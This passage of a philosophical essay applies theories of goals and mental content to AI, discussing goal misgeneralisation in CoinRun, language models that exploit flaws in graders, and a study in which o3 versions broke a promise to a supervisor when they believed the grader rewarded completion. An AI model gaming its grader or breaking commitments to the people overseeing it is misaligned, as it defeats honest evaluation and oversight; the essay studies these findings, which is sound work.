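The representational account has the same difficulty. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) asks why, if we credit the frog with the concept of a fly, we shouldn't also credit it with the concept of a small, dark, flying thing. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) calls a general form of this difficulty Fodor's disjunction problem. A theory of content has to explain how a state can be about one specific thing when other things also cause it. Otherwise the frog's state might mean "fly or pellet", and the frog would not be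 wrong when a pellet caused it.

Theorists who appeal to history disagree about the answer. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) explains that, on Shea's theory, content depends on why the snapping persisted. It persisted because the dark things tended to be flies, or nutritious, not because they were dark. Karen Neander instead asks which features of the environment a perceptual state has the function of responding to, and so, according to *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), she concludes that the frog's state represents small, dark, moving objects. Shea's answer still leaves open whether the frog is after flies or anything nutritious.

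Buckner (2022) argues against Dretske in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content* that learning does little to settle what a state indicates. Suppose a bird is learning to catch insects, and the state that triggers its pecking occurs 100 times. A small dark speck is present every time, prey 90 times, a fly 80 times and a housefly 50 times. If a state indicates only what it correlates with perfectly, the bird's state indicates specks, and the ten pecks at inedible things weren't mistakes. If a weaker correlation is enough, the state also indicates prey, flies and houseflies, and Dretske has no good way to choose among them.

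Buckner proposes that the content of a state is whatever the learner tends to track better over time as it responds to its own prediction errors. If a bird gradually learns to ignore pellets, it was pursuing more than specks, while a frog that never learns this probably represents only specks. This gives a principled answer for flexible learners, but it applies less clearly to a machine whose weights no longer change.

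### Running past the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) produced this problem in a machine. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers then put it in random places, the agent still dodged and jumped competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation because the agent kept its abilities in the new levels but used them to pursue the wrong goal.

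An agent that runs right will hit some coins by accident, so its score alone can mislead. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava, which could explain the difference without any interest in coins.

"Go right" and "go to the wall" had also coincided during training. To separate them, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and ran straight through it every time, so it wasn't trying to get to the wall.

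Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels made the agent pursue it much more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the last fifth of the level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere. The general remedy, which *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) also discusses, is to train on situations where the intended goal and its substitutes lead to different behavior. But a little variety isn't always enough. Langosco and colleagues varied the position of cheese in a maze within a growing region around the top right corner, and the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

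### Reward, outcome and goal

In CoinRun, the learning algorithm receives a reward signal of 10 when the agent touches the coin. Judging by its behavior, the trained agent's goal is to get as far right as possible. People often fail to distinguish the reward signal, the outcome that produces it, and the agent's goal when they say that an agent "wants reward".

A proponent of the feedback account can identify the signal and the outcome without looking inside the trained agent. The programmer can find the signal in the training record and check what produces it by removing the coin. The agent would have received no signal for reaching the end of a level without a coin, although it never had a chance to find this out. With an animal, an experimenter can see that food followed the lever press, but has to look inside the animal to find the signal that the food triggered.

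The agent's goal is harder to identify. Butlin's theory derives goals from the learning that promoted reward, so it treats running past the coin as a failure. That is a reasonable standard for judging the agent, but it predicts the agent's behavior poorly. The agent can jump over an obstacle to reach the end of a level, but it doesn't use this ability to get a coin on the way. This counts against the reply, which a defender of the theory might make, that the agent is trying to get the coin and is simply bad at it.

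The history does help explain how such a goal arises. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to collect keys and use them to open chests, with rewards only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good plan. When they reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though half the keys were useless. Sometimes it tried to reach the pictures of keys in its on-screen inventory. Learning from reward often makes a means attractive, as it did with the bottle caps in Lind's simulation. This explains why an agent might come to pursue keys, but it doesn't let us predict that the agent will keep pursuing them when they are no longer useful.

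### Models that follow the grader

A language model that learns to write programs has more possible goals than the CoinRun agent. Its reward might come from a grader, an automated process that tests the program. The model's goal might be to write a working program, to pass the tests, or to produce whatever the grader scores highly. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes models that learned to exploit flaws in how their work was scored, for instance by copying text to raise their scores on automatic measures.

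Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tried to separate these goals by changing what a model believes about its grader. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, because a model told the grader's preferences in its prompt might disbelieve them or recognise a test. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while the company's leadership demands honesty, and in the other's, these preferences are reversed. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

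The models were versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of its reinforcement learning, without safety training. The table shows how often they broke the promise.

| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Naming two parties with opposite preferences was important because, in preliminary experiments that named only one, models inferred that other people wanted the same thing. Following the grader could then have been a way of pleasing users. Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless choices of coding style. As training went on, the models sided more with the grader against users, leadership and an invented EU law, while their choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little. This makes it less likely that the later models were just better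 at absorbing documents.

The experiment resembles outcome devaluation because the model acquired new information away from the task, and its behaviour changed before the new behaviour had been rewarded. The documents described what the grader rewards, not what AI models do, so the model wasn't just copying an example. By the standard that Heyes and Dickinson apply to rats, something like a belief about the grader affected the model's behaviour.

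Such a model may not pursue reward, or may do so only in some situations. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as varying in degree with the kind of task, and they count a model as reward-seeking even if it pleases its grader to serve some further goal. "Pursues the score" can also mean different things. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* distinguishes wanting a high reward for the whole episode, wanting each individual action reinforced, and wanting to be deployed. A model with any of these goals might break the same promise.

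Training on one task sometimes also changes behaviour on very different ones. In *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans rewarded a language model for its payoff in repeated games of the Prisoner's Dilemma against a cooperative opponent. The model learned to betray the opponent, and then behaved more selfishly in other tests, including one about sharing with someone else. The reward was for points in a single game, and its definition did not specify whether the model should learn a tactic for that game or a more general selfishness.

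### Unity of purpose

Most agents have several goals, which can interfere with each other. In *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose*, Shea (2025) argues that theories of agency based on inner representations have neglected this.

Shea distinguishes outcome-directedness from goal-directedness. Outcome-directedness concerns only behaviour, such as whether a system tends to bring about a certain result. Goal-directedness, in Shea's sense, requires real internal representations that the system uses to choose and control what it does. Someone who adopts Dennett's "intentional stance" attributes beliefs and desires to a system where this makes its behaviour predictable, and doesn't need to find such representations.

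Accounts based on behaviour automatically require some coherence. If the CoinRun agent ran right, then left, then stood still for no apparent reason, no goal would predict its movements and we would have no grounds for attributing one to it. Langosco and colleagues call a policy goal-directed if the hypothesis that it is pursuing some reward fits its movements better than the hypothesis that it is an unoptimised device. In a small grid, their method gave a policy that always went to the goal's old location a 0.9999 probability of being an agent. The probability was 0.07 for a policy that had memorised one route and moved at random when it started elsewhere.

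Realists about representation usually treat whether a system contains one representation as largely independent of whether it contains another, as Sprevak and Fallon say in *Intro to the Symposium*. So a system could represent food as one goal and social status as another, without anything to make the two work together. In *Representation and Agency*, Shea gives the example of holding back at a buffet because one's friends would disapprove. Someone who cared mostly about food at one moment and mostly about friends at the next might overeat, apologise and overeat again, and end up with neither a pleasant meal nor the friends' respect. Shea concludes that realists should add a requirement of coherence. The requirement comes in degrees, since people are often quite incoherent, and it matters more as a system's ways of pursuing goals become more complex.

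The feedback account seems to need this addition too. If each habit gets its purpose from its own past successes, a rat could have two habits that have each succeeded often but regularly undo each other's work. Butlin's version handles this case better, because the learning must promote one kind of feedback over a whole episode, and undoing one's own work usually wastes reward.

A single reward might therefore supply the unity. Suppose a learner gets 2 points for taking a second plate at the buffet and loses 5 if its friends notice and think less of it. If it learns to maximise its total, it will skip the second plate whenever that loss is likely. The reward puts both concerns on the same scale, so nobody has to design a separate mechanism for weighing them.

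This works for situations like those in training, but may not extend beyond them. The CoinRun system had a "critic" that learned to estimate future reward and an "actor" that learned to choose moves with the critic's help, both trained on the same reward. The critic gave its highest values to positions next to the end wall, and whether a coin was visible made no significant difference. The actor ran through the wall when it could. The actor was consistent enough for an account based on behaviour, but a realist who read the critic's values as the system's goals would find that the actor's behaviour didn't match them.

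Brown and Young (2026) report a more encouraging result in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 108 agents to reach an object in a maze, such as a red cross, and then trained some of them to reach a second object. They tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, placing both objects in a maze and recording which one it reached first. Each training maze had contained only one object, so the agents were never rewarded for ranking objects consistently. Yet when Brown and Young used three quarters of an agent's choices to score every object, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would prefer in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

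So some coherence can appear without anyone rewarding it, but it is a weaker kind than Shea's example requires. An agent that set off for the cross, turned back towards the diamond and finally reached the cross would still count as choosing the cross. And a consistent ranking might just come from adding up how attractive an object's colour and shape are, without weighing one goal against another.

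The agents also kept some of their attraction to the first object after training on the second. Developers usually train language models in several stages with different aims, so they lack the single reward that the buffet learner had. Any unity the models have must come from how the stages combine, or from something in the model that resolves conflicts between the stages' aims.

### Predicting behaviour outside training

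The feedback account can predict what a system will do in an unfamiliar situation only if it specifies which past situations the new one resembles. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, although its reward history fits both choices equally well. Brown and Young's networks, by contrast, tended to follow shape more than colour.

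Brown and Young show how much we can predict from a network's training history once we know which inputs it treats as similar. Their model, based partly on theories of associative learning in animals, gives each colour and shape a value. Training on an object changes the values of its features until they add up to a fixed target, and the values of more noticeable features change more.

Suppose the target is 4, all values start at 0, and every feature is equally noticeable. Training on a red cross raises red and cross to 2 each. If training then switches to a red diamond, the object already has a value of 2 because it is red, so the remaining 2 is split equally, raising red to 3 and diamond to 1. Faced with a blue cross and a blue diamond, the agent should prefer the cross, although its latest rewards were all for diamonds. When it reaches one of the two, it should reach the cross about 73%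 of the time. If the training order is reversed, it should prefer the diamond.

The real model has 57 adjustable numbers for all 298 agents in the larger dataset, while each agent's network has 4.8 million. When Brown and Young fitted the model using only agents with one stage of training, it could still predict the preferences of agents with two stages. The order of the stages mattered less than the example suggests, since a version of the model that ignored it did nearly as well.

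This is the best evidence here that an agent's behaviour in new situations can be predicted from its history of reward, without examining that agent. But Brown and Young had to observe many similar agents to find out which features their networks detect and confuse. A representational theorist could describe these findings as facts about how the networks represent objects, and a feedback theorist could describe them as facts about similarity of response, but their predictions would be the same.

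Looking inside a system doesn't guarantee a better prediction of what it will do. Anyone who thought the critic's values were the CoinRun agent's goal would have expected it to stop at the wall, and would have been wrong all 114 times. The investigator has to find a state that controls what the system does. Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, suggests a useful standard, that a state represents a goal only if it can help bring about an outcome in a way that isn't tied to one behaviour. To show that the CoinRun agent represents the end of the level as its goal, an investigator would want to change a state inside it and see the agent get to a different place, past whatever obstacles were in between.

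Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that either approach can discover a system's goal objectively. A mouse that looks for cheese might want this piece, any cheese or just something yellow, and the same goal could take different physical forms in different systems. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that another network couldn't predict from the weights which task each had learned. But these networks only sorted data into classes, so on Butlin's theory they had no goals to find. The experiment also tested only one method, which reads many networks at once, whereas the work on Sokoban changed a plan inside a single network and altered its moves. Even if we can never state a goal exactly, the permeable wall ruled out one candidate quite conclusively.

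The results of Højmark and colleagues' experiment are harder to predict from rewards alone. The two copies of the late model had earned the same rewards before they read different documents. Someone who knew only those rewards might have expected both copies to finish the task and break the promise, but one did so only 9% of the time. The copies differed because they believed different things about the grader. But the early copies had read the same two sets of documents and differed much less. The reinforcement learning between the early and late versions probably explains why those beliefs came to matter so much.
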